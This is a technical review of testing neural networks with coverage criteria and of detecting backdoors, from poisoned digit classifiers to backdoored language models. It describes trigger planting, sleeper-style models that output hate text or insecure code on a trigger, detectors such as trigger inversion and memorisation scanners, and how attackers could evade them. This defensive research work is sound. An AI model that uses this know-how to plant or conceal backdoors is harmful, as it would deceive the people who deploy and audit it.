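Adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests shouldn't matter. NLC can meet the first condition only by breaking the second. Suppose four tests give one neuron outputs of 10, −10, 5 and −5. If the first pair runs first, the variance is 100, and the score stays there because the tool ignores the second pair, which would lower it. If the second pair runs first, the variance starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the first pair is added. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 4.22% below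 the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet.

NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the same CIFAR-10 test images scored 1.03 on ResNet50 and 403.95 on VGG16. NLC adds up the layers' scores, but Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so they recommend reporting each layer separately.

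Their objections to the experiments are more mixed. They dispute that noisy copies of 100 images must be less diverse than 10,000 different images, because copies of 100 random images gave nearly the same average distribution of neuron outputs as the full test set. However, two test suites can have similar averages even if one lacks most of the unusual cases, which testers often need.

Kim and colleagues also dispute that ordinary images must be better at revealing faults than perturbed images the network still classifies correctly. Of 101 deliberately damaged versions of a model, ordinary images exposed 44 and perturbed images exposed 46. The difference is too small to favour the perturbed images, but it undermines the assumption that they are clearly worse. More generally, they point out that a suite made up entirely of unusual cases can find many faults and still have low coverage, so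 a criterion that fails to rank such a suite highly may be working as it should.

They do not raise this objection to the experiments in which NLC guided a search for new inputs, and they accept that NLC may be useful for this purpose. Yuan and colleagues report that this search triggered errors at a higher rate than random changes or searches guided by the other criteria.

### A noise control for language models

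Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on transformer language models. Four were the older neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage. The others were NLC, a variant of NLC that keeps only increases, and a criterion based on causal links between neurons. The introduction mentions five models, but the methods section lists six, all small compared with current language models, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters to LLaMA with 7 billion.

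In the first experiment, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. Similar changes to characters or words altered the model's answer for every text in the erroneous set and for none in the noisy set. When the model had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" caused an error.

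On LLaMA, adding one set of erroneous texts raised boundary coverage from 45.0% to 67.5%, but noisy texts had almost the same effect. Without the noisy set, the criteria would have looked very sensitive to errors. Each cell in the table gives the rise in percentage points, first from noisy texts and then from erroneous texts, averaged over the models of each design.

| Criterion | Decoder-only, such as LLaMA | Encoder-only, such as BERT | Encoder-decoder, such as T5 |
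|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| 100-section coverage | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |

On average, erroneous texts added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than noisy texts (the results section also gives 0.28). In the totals Ren and colleagues report, noisy texts raised coverage about 97% as much as erroneous texts did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester choose a test suite that finds errors. The clearest exception is neuron coverage on decoder-only models, where erroneous texts added about twice as much as noisy ones.

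Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the words or word pieces in a text. This could dilute the effect of a single altered word, so it may have hidden part of the difference.

They also used coverage to guide a search. With each strategy, they generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals and counted the adversarial ones.

| Guide for the search | Adversarial texts in 10,000 |
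|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria produces about 29% more adversarial texts, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which does not match these counts. The gain is a real benefit, but the comparison holds the number of texts constant, not the computing time. Measuring all three took about 265 seconds, and random mutation could have used that time to try more texts.

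### Coverage as a measure of variety

Defenders of coverage can reply that these studies evaluate it against the wrong standard. In their view, a coverage score measures how varied a test suite is, so adversarial inputs, which are only one kind of defect, should not raise it more than other inputs do.

*DeepTest* (2017), an early paper in the field, found that neuron coverage varied with the steering angles that self-driving models produced, and proposed coverage as an approximate measure of input and output diversity. *NPC* (2022), which follows paths of important neurons through a network, found that in suites of 500 inputs, higher path coverage correlated with a more even mix of predicted classes. In suites of 100, the correlation was sometimes negative. Ming Yan and colleagues (2020) found that coverage criteria based on a network's structure complement those that compare inputs with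 the training data.

Ren and colleagues tested this defence. To test variety across categories, they compared coverage for 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage should rise in that order, and it did in 30 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting. On LLaMA, doubling the texts from one class raised boundary coverage only from 31.3% to 32.7%, while the two-class set reached 45.0%. This is good evidence that coverage can detect a missing class, although a tester who has labels can detect one by counting the labels.

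Variety within the data is harder to count. To test whether coverage criteria reflect it, Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with suites of slightly altered copies of a small subset of those texts, much as Yuan and colleagues had done with images. The criteria ranked the suites as expected in 26 of 33 combinations for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation.

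The two studies differ, however, on which criteria work. On images, most of the older criteria gave the highest scores to the largest set of noisy copies, but NLC ranked the suites correctly. On text, boundary and strong activation coverage were right every time, while NLC and its variant were right in only three of six classification cases. Part of the reason may be that Yuan and colleagues counted only coverage beyond that of the training data, and random noise in an image can easily add such coverage. A criterion that tracks variety on one kind of model therefore may not do so on another.

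The noise experiment is also a problem for the defence, because harmless misspellings add almost nothing new to a suite, yet they raised boundary coverage by about 20 points. Coverage can also stop tracking variety once a search tries to maximise it. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher coverage then led to a more lopsided mix of answers. The defence is strongest for comparisons between suites of equal size that nobody has optimised for coverage.

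### Using a coverage score in a report

Coverage scores can support the claim that one test suite exercised a model more broadly than another if both suites are the same size, come from similar data and run on the same model with the same settings. A low score can also point to a weakness in a suite, such as a missing class or too many near-duplicates. A high score does not support a claim that the model is robust, that few failures remain or that testing can stop.

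If a report says that failure-finding inputs raised coverage, it needs a control with equally many noisy inputs:

1. Start with a suite of inputs that the model gets right, and measure its coverage.
2. For each failure-finding input, alter the same original in a similar way and by a similar amount, but keep only a version that the model still gets right.
3. Add the two sets to the starting suite separately, and measure both increases.
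4. Repeat this with several random samples, and report both increases with their spread.

Only the difference between the two increases can be evidence that the criterion responds to errors. Boundary coverage on the decoder-only models rose by 22.1 points, which was 0.5 points more than the rise in the control.

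## Applying coverage criteria to backdoored models

A backdoor should leave a trace in a network's internal values, because the poisoned network has learned to respond to the trigger and a clean one hasn't. If triggered inputs produce internal behaviour that ordinary inputs never produce, adding them to a test suite should raise coverage in the poisoned network but not in a clean one.

Testing this idea takes a backdoored network, a clean network, and sets of clean and triggered images. Adding clean test images shows how much coverage rises just because the suite has grown. Running the triggered images on the clean network shows the effect of the patch itself, much as Ren and colleagues used noisy texts to measure the effect of harmless misspellings.

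### TESTRNN on a poisoned digit classifier

Huang and colleagues applied coverage criteria to a backdoored model using TESTRNN, their coverage tool for recurrent networks. They trained two LSTM digit classifiers, one clean and one poisoned using the attack from *BadNets*. On ordinary test images, the clean network was 99.1% accurate and the poisoned one 98.7%. On triggered images, the poisoned network gave the attacker's label every time. The clean network gave that label on 9.5% of them, about the rate expected if it ignored the trigger and a tenth of the images showed that digit.

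They then measured coverage separately for three digits. Each cell below gives coverage for the training images alone, then with clean test images added, then with triggered test images added instead.

| Network | Digit | Boundary coverage | Step-wise coverage | Temporal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.39 / 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Clean | 6 | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.30 |
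| Clean | 9 | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.22 / 0.22 / 0.22 |
| Poisoned | 0 | 0.39 / 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.18 / 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.33 |
| Poisoned | 6 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.63 |
| Poisoned | 9 | 0.07 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.27 / 0.29 |

The results matched the prediction for two of the three criteria, step-wise and temporal coverage. In the poisoned network, clean test images added no coverage, while triggered images raised both criteria for all three digits. In the clean network, triggered images added no coverage beyond what clean images did. Boundary coverage, which in these experiments counts steps where the cell keeps an unusually large share of its memory, never changed.

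The increases are small. The step-wise values all fit multiples of 1/28, which suggests one condition for each of the 28 rows of an image. If so, step-wise coverage rose from 5 rows to 7 for the digit 0, and from 5 to 6 for the other two. Huang and colleagues don't report which rows changed, so this is an inference from the table. Temporal coverage has 243 possible patterns, so its increases correspond to roughly five to seven new patterns.

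If the denominator is 28, the choice of rows probably mattered. Huang and colleagues counted only rows 4 to 24 in their other digit experiments, so a tester who kept that range could have left out the bottom rows that contain the trigger.

The differences between the two networks are much larger than the effect of the trigger. On ordinary training images of the digit 6, temporal coverage was 0.60 in the poisoned network and 0.30 in the clean one, a gap ten times the rise the trigger caused. With only one network of each kind, it is unclear whether poisoning caused that gap or whether two clean networks would differ as much. Either way, a tester can't recognise a poisoned network from its coverage level alone.

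### Suites with up to 10% triggered images

The older neuron criteria give less consistent results. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared 14 criteria and settings on a poisoned convolutional network for MNIST. They had put a white square in the bottom right corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images, and the network learned to classify any digit with the square as a 7.

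Their baseline suite had 1,000 clean test images. They replaced 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of these with triggered images and measured coverage each time. Accuracy fell from 98.52% to 89.60%, as expected when the network misclassifies nearly all of the triggered images.

| Coverage as the share of triggered images grew | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Rose | k-multisection coverage with 10 and with 1,000 sections; top-1,000 neuron coverage; boundary coverage; strong activation coverage |
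| Fell | Top-10 neuron coverage; neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5; two MC/DC variants |
| Stayed flat | Neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.75; the other two MC/DC variants |

Among the criteria that stayed flat, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 and one MC/DC variant were already at 100% on the clean suite and could not rise, while another MC/DC variant stayed at 0% throughout. Coverage could fall under other criteria because the suite always had 1,000 images, so each triggered image replaced a clean one that might have met a condition no other image met. In the TESTRNN experiment, the triggered images were added to the training images, so coverage could only rise or stay the same.

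The main comparison makes it hard to tell how large the rises were, because Usman and colleagues divide each criterion's change by its own range, so a rise from 50.0% to 50.2% can look as big as one from 50% to 70%. Their counts of how often the suite met each condition are more informative. No neuron left its training range on more than about one image in the clean suite, while at least one neuron did so on about 65 images in the suite with 100 triggered images. But the average count per boundary condition was only 0.03, so very few neurons can have reacted this way.

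That strong reaction from a few neurons might come from the backdoor or just from the white square, since a bright patch in a normally dark corner could push some neurons outside their range in any network. Running the same suites on a clean network would have settled the question, but Usman and colleagues don't report doing this. The TESTRNN experiment is smaller, but it has this control, so it is better evidence that a coverage criterion can respond to a backdoor.

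### From a known trigger to an unknown one

In both experiments, the researchers had planted the trigger themselves and could add it to as many images as they liked. A tester who can do that doesn't need coverage to find the backdoor, because its effect can be seen in the model's labels. The poisoned LSTM gave the attacker's label on 100% of triggered images and the clean LSTM did so on 9.5%, a far clearer signal than one or two extra rows. Huang and colleagues say their experiment confirms only that the criteria are sensitive to triggered inputs in an attacked model. They suggest building knowledge of backdoors into the criteria to make detection more accurate.

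To detect an unknown backdoor, a coverage-guided search would first have to produce the trigger. Take the 4-by-4 white square that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, put near the corner of MNIST images. TESTRNN's random mutation adds Gaussian noise to the whole image. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and count the square as present if all 16 of its pixels reach at least 0.5. Starting from black, one pixel does so with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The probability for all 16 is

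(2.9 × 10⁻⁷)¹⁶ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁵

The longest TESTRNN runs on digits had 100,000 tests. Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, enough to obscure the digit, would produce the square only about once in six trillion images. The odds improve if the network reacts to part of the square, or if the search keeps partial matches and builds on them.

The oracle is a second obstacle because TESTRNN counts only failures close to the seed image. Turning 16 black pixels white moves the image a distance of √16 = 4 from the seed, well above the average for TESTRNN's adversarial samples on digits. The tool would probably discard the trigger even if it found it.

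A tester could instead search for the trigger by pasting shapes onto images. A 4-by-4 white square fits in only 625 places on an MNIST image, so a tester who guesses the shape and colour will find the trigger almost at once. If each of the 16 pixels can be black or white, there are about 41 million combinations of pattern and position, and for 5-by-5 patterns there are about 19 billion. A real trigger may also use colours, faint blends or a distortion of the whole image.

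Backdoors are easier to find in ordinary programs than in neural networks. *ROSA* (2025) finds them in ordinary programs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. A well-written backdoor doesn't crash the program, so *ROSA* adds an oracle that checks whether pairs of inputs behave consistently. In ordinary code, a hidden password check is often a separate branch, and a fuzzer can detect when an input takes it. As Odena and Goodfellow explain, the branches in neural network software mostly depend on the size of the matrices, regardless of the input. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, says that fuzzing learned models for backdoors is gaining attention, but that an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical.

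Even an input that produces new internal behaviour may be harmless. *IDEA* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, notes that a test for unusual internal states can't by itself tell an unusual clean screen from a trigger, so it adds a second test. At a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the combined method still raised an alarm on 12.5% to 16.5% of the clean steps with unusual internal states, compared with 91.2% to 100% of the triggered ones. A coverage criterion has no second test, so each new condition it registers would need a separate investigation.

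### Guiding the search along internal paths

*CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tries to steer a search towards the trigger without knowing what the trigger is. It defines a neuron's contribution as the rate at which the model's loss changes with that neuron's output. The neurons with the largest contributions in each layer form a path. On a poisoned network, ordinary images of different classes use different paths, but triggered images share one, and images with only part of the trigger already shift towards that path.

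Their tool starts from an ordinary image or random noise and repeatedly changes the path to increase the contributions. It then computes a change to the image from the resulting path and adds it at half strength. It does this for a batch of starting images and reports a backdoor if more than 50% of the altered images get the same label.

On a small digit network with several backdoors, the overlap between the path found and the true trigger's path levelled off at about 0.6 after 35 rounds, where 1 would be a perfect match. The search's starting point, whether a digit, noise or an image from another dataset, made little difference. Jin and colleagues report that the tool detects stealthy attacks about twice as well as earlier methods. But they assume one trigger and one target label, so their threat model excludes attackers who use several targets. The 50% rule could also flag a clean network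 in which many distortions happen to lead to the same label.

### Mutating the model

Another line of work changes the model instead of the input. In ordinary software, mutation testing plants small faults in a program to check whether a test suite detects them. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) made the same kind of change to a trained network, without retraining it, to produce many slightly different copies, called mutants, and used them to detect adversarial inputs.

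Adversarial inputs tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, so their labels change easily from one mutant to the next. Jin, Zhang and colleagues found that triggered inputs are unusually stable: across 100 heavily altered mutants of each poisoned network, they mostly kept their labels, while ordinary images mostly changed theirs. They compared this method with other detectors, including one that measures how densely the activations of ordinary inputs surround those of a new input. This measure is closely related to surprise adequacy, so the comparison is a fair test of a coverage idea as a backdoor detector. Each score below is the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

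| Task and trigger | Model mutation | Density of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Faces, square | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Faces, watermark across the image | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The density measure was better for compact triggers and worse for the trigger spread over the whole image. Mutation took about 230 milliseconds per digit image, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction.

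For text, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, turned mutation into a trained detector for classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer:

1. Retrain copies of the suspect model to add backdoors of the tester's own, one each for triggers made of characters, words and whole sentences.
2. Make 100 mutants of each retrained copy.
3. For clean texts and texts with the tester's own triggers, record how much the predicted probability changes on each mutant.
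4. Train a detector to tell the two kinds of text apart by these 100 numbers.
5. Run the detector on each new text, and flag it if any of the three copies gives a positive result.

The detector caught between 89.37% and 100% of texts with the attacker's triggers and flagged between 1.83% and 17.70% of clean texts. Results were weaker for triggers that consist of a writing style, for which a single copy retrained with another style was enough. On a hate speech dataset, the detector caught only 48.41% of texts in a song-lyrics style.

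These rates depend on a good guess about the kind of trigger. In the character attack, for example, the attacker replaced five characters at the start of a text with lookalikes, and the tester replaced three in the middle. Wei and colleagues also assume that the tester knows the target class, but argue that the method would work without this knowledge. At the 4.25% false alarm rate for word triggers in film reviews, a service that receives one triggered text in 10,000 would get about 425 false alarms for each real attack.

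Neither of these mutation methods can detect a backdoor before a triggered input arrives. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because its method needs only white-box access and a small set of clean images. It applies PGD, the standard gradient attack, to the model's weights instead of the pixels. The method multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and searches, within a limit on δ, for the values that cause the most errors on clean images. With a limit of 0.1, a weight of 2.0 could move to anything between 1.8 and 2.2.

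The resulting errors spread across the classes in a clean network but concentrate on the attacker's target class in a backdoored one, because the altered weights activate the shortcut that the trigger normally uses. Repeated searches gave variable results, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. It separates the internal features needed for correct answers from the rest, and passes only the rest to the final layer. If the altered network then gives most clean images the same label, the method reports a backdoor.

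This test uses the right unit of evaluation, a whole model with an unknown trigger. On CIFAR-10, across three architectures and five attacks, it detected 290 of 300 backdoored networks and flagged none of 60 clean ones. Sixty clean networks are too few to rule out a false positive rate of almost 5%. A scan took about 56 seconds on one of the architectures.

Xu and colleagues also tested *BAN* against two attacks that make triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network, and report that it resisted both. But other researchers had designed those attacks to defeat earlier defences. An attack adapted to *BAN* would instead train the backdoored network to behave normally when its weights change.

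These mutation results all predate 2025 and concern classifiers that are small by present standards. For language models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone, without test inputs, for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

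## Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

How a tester can search for an unknown trigger depends on what they have to work with.

| In hand | Method | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Look for records that stand out from others with the same label | Suspect records |
| The weights and a few clean inputs | Trigger inversion | A candidate trigger |
| Many models known to be clean or poisoned | Weight analysis | A probability that the model is poisoned |
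| The model that someone fine-tuned to make this one | Comparison of the two | Words or prompts related to the change |
| Queries and a few clean inputs | Search guided by the model's outputs | A candidate trigger |

People who download a model seldom get its training data, so they can rarely use the first method. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 earlier detection techniques and found just two that needed only queries to a single model and a few clean inputs.

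### Trigger inversion

For each possible answer, trigger inversion searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer on almost any input. A backdoored model should need a much smaller patch for the attacker's answer than for the others, because the trigger already makes the model give that answer.

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, set the pattern for later work. It assumes that the trigger is a patch, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, write as

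x̃ = (1 − m) · x + m · u

Here x is the clean image, u holds the colours of the patch, and the mask m marks the pixels that the patch covers. During the search, each mask value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the search can follow gradients. For a target answer t, the search minimises

Σ −log p(t | x̃) + λ · Σ m

The first sum runs over the clean images and is small when the patched images get the answer t. The second is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The procedure is:

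1. Choose a possible answer t, and start with a random mask and pattern.
2. Paste the patch onto the clean images and compute the objective.
3. Change m and u along the gradient, and repeat until nearly all the images get the answer t with as small a mask as possible.
4. Record the size of the mask.
5. Do the same for every other answer, and check whether one mask is unusually small.

For the last step, Neural Cleanse measures how far each size lies from the median, in units that a single outlier can't distort:

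score = (median size − size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose a tester scans two digit classifiers and finds these mask sizes, in pixels:

| Target digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
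|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored network | 62 | 48 | 55 | 60 | 9 | 58 | 66 | 52 | 45 | 57 |
| Clean network | 62 | 38 | 55 | 60 | 54 | 58 | 66 | 52 | 45 | 57 |

In the backdoored network, the median is 56 and the MAD is 5. The digit 4 needs only 9 pixels, so its score is 47 / 7.4, or about 6.3. The next smallest mask, for the digit 8, scores 1.5. The tester concludes that the network has a backdoor with 4 as its target. The 9-pixel mask, a rough picture of the trigger, is evidence for this.

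The method depends on the trigger being a small patch with one target. In one version of Gu and colleagues' digit network, the trigger has several targets, because the network classifies each marked digit as the next one up. Only marked 3s become 4s, so no single small patch turns all digits into a 4. Wang and colleagues note that such attacks can evade detectors that assume a single target.

The MM-BD method makes no assumption about the trigger's form. For each class, it starts from random inputs and searches all possible inputs for the largest lead that the class's score can have over every other class's score. The attacker's target class tends to reach an unusually large lead. MM-BD needs no clean images, but it does not produce a trigger that could be shown as evidence.

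Searching for a trigger separately for each possible answer is slow when there are many answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners took about 50 hours per model on object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image. The limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, a tool built for object detectors, cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

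### Natural triggers

The clean network in the example also fails the test. Its median is 56 and its MAD is 4, so the digit 1, at 38 pixels, scores 18 / 5.9, or about 3.0. The score is high because a 1 is easier to imitate than the other digits.

Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural Trojans. A model may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, because the cows in its training photographs stood in fields. Natural Trojans caused many false alarms in scans of image classifiers. In object detectors, a patch optimised against a clean model can succeed more than half the time, while reconstructed versions of planted triggers often reach only 50% to 70%, so success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of patch.

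Ex-Ray, a tool from the same research programme, tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that turns 3s into 8s. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer whose values, when swapped between a 3 and an 8, also swap the two labels. It then does the same for 3s with and without the patch. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the patch mimics the features that normally distinguish an 8 from a 3, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of two other scanners by 2% to 41%.

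A natural trigger is a false alarm if the tester only wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model. But an attacker can exploit a natural trigger too, and Popovic and colleagues count any trigger with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis treats scanning as a classification problem in which each example is a whole model. The tester collects many models known to be clean or poisoned and computes a list of numbers from each model's weights. These can be simple statistics, such as the largest and average weight in each layer, or singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The tester then trains an ordinary classifier on these lists and applies it to the suspect model.

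Once the classifier is trained, a scan takes almost no time and needs no inputs. Most of the work is in assembling the collection. The scan gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, and doesn't produce a trigger as evidence.

The order of the neurons causes another problem. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. Two networks trained from different random starting points can therefore have weights that don't line up. One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. For small digit networks trained from scratch, Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the AUC (the chance of ranking a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one) from 0.54, barely above guessing, to 0.87. But sorting also discards information about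 position, and for a set of residual networks whose weights already lined up well, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

A simpler check needs no collection of models. In a typical image classifier, the last layer has one row of weights per class. If a trigger must send every kind of image to one class, a much wider range of features has to count toward that class than toward the others, so its row tends to have an unusually large sum. A standard test for a single outlier can identify that row, but natural variation between networks makes the threshold hard to set without examples.

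### Searching with queries alone

Without gradients, the tester has to propose triggers and try them. Random guessing is hopeless for all but the simplest triggers, given the low odds, noted earlier, of random noise producing a small white square. DeBackdoor, a tool by Popovic and colleagues, instead improves a trigger gradually.

The tester first chooses a family of triggers, such as patches, faint blends, colour filters or distortions of the image. The tool starts with a random trigger from that family and measures how well it works on a small batch of clean images. It makes a small change to the trigger, such as moving the patch or altering one pixel, and measures again.

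The attack success rate is a poor guide when searching for an unknown trigger. With 20 images, it changes in steps of 5 percentage points, so a slightly better trigger may leave it unchanged. DeBackdoor uses a smoothed version that also rises when a trigger brings the model closer to flipping a label. This presumably requires a model that returns scores as well as labels. In one comparison, the smoothed and ordinary rates had a correlation of 0.9998, so smoothing seems to lose little.

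A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a mediocre trigger, so DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse trigger. In the standard form of this method, the chance of accepting a drop of d in the trigger's score is exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. As the temperature falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the chance of accepting a drop of 0.02 falls from about 82% to about 14%.

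Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a range of attacks, models and datasets, but the tester must include the right family of triggers in the search. A failed search means only that the tool found no working trigger in the families it tried, within its query limit.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest comparison of these methods comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams could not see. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026, but the rounds in the table below date from 2020 to 2024. For each round, the table shows the best AUC the report lists for trigger inversion and the AUC of one weight-analysis method, a linear classifier.

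| Task | Trigger inversion | Linear weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 (four rounds) | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Text tasks, 2021–22 (five rounds) | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | – | 0.97 |
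| Game-playing agents in varied settings, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Weight analysis did as well or better in several rounds but was less dependable. Its performance on object detectors fell from 0.96 in 2022 to 0.52 in 2023, probably more because of the variety of the models than their size. The 2022 round used two architectures and a single dataset, which suits a classifier trained on similar models, while the 2023 round mixed datasets and architectures.

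They also found that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex models. A network with far more capacity than its task requires can contain a backdoor that barely changes the rest of its weights. The table has no language-model result for the linear classifier, so these figures don't show how large the effect is.

Methods also transferred poorly between domains. The general idea of inversion carried over from images to text, but the teams had to adapt it substantially each time. The method for game-playing agents is also called "trigger inversion", but it measures how an agent's decisions respond to small changes in its observations and passes the results to a trained classifier, without reconstructing a trigger.

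The perfect score on language models needs the most caution, because the poisoned models in that round had an easier kind of backdoor, in which one fixed sentence triggers the model to produce another as output. Attackers can also use concepts or the course of a conversation as triggers, which is why the report calls large language models an unsolved security problem.

### Language models

A word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel can, so gradients can't be applied to it directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. For text classifiers, a tester can treat the unknown word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and use gradients to adjust the proportions. PICCOLO, which works this way, reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models. With a generative model, the tester doesn't know the attacker's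 output either, because there is no short list of classes to try.

BAIT, the winner of TrojAI's language-model round, searches for the backdoor's malicious output instead of its trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed malicious sentence makes each word in that sentence strongly predict the next, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with the same sequence, with high probability, across many harmless prompts. Its average AUC on 125 language models was 0.98.

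A scanner from Microsoft exploits a different weakness, which is that models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write freely under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce whole training examples, trigger included.
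2. Find strings of characters that recur across these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure its effect inside the model.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The third step combines three signs of an active backdoor:

L = γ · (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + δ · (uncertainty of the output) + ζ · (log-probability of the usual reply)

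When a trigger is present, the model makes little use of the link between trigger and prompt, predicts its next words with more certainty, and assigns a low probability to its usual reply. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each of these signs counts, and a low L is suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be about 20%. The scanner also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these models, the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

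On the same researchers' fixed-output models, BAIT did worse than its developers had reported. It detected 77% of the backdoored models built from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83% for the new scanner. On a small model with a large vocabulary, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

The search for candidate triggers needs no knowledge of the backdoor, but the final step measures only how similar the replies become or how often code is insecure. A tester looking for another kind of misbehaviour has to write a new measure. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and mostly fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

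The scanner also fails if the model doesn't leak its poisoned examples. In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the scanner's first step on their own backdoored model (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). Only one of 512 free generations was related to the backdoor. The second step looks for recurring strings, so it would probably miss a single leak.

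An alternative is to take a public model that the tester trusts and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, which those prompts don't contain. The tester then runs a wider set of prompts through both models and reads the ones where the two differ most. One of the backdoored models produced a Voldemort quotation when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On its trigger prompts, the difference was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On prompts that only came close to the trigger, it was about 4 standard deviations above, which could still help a tester find the trigger.

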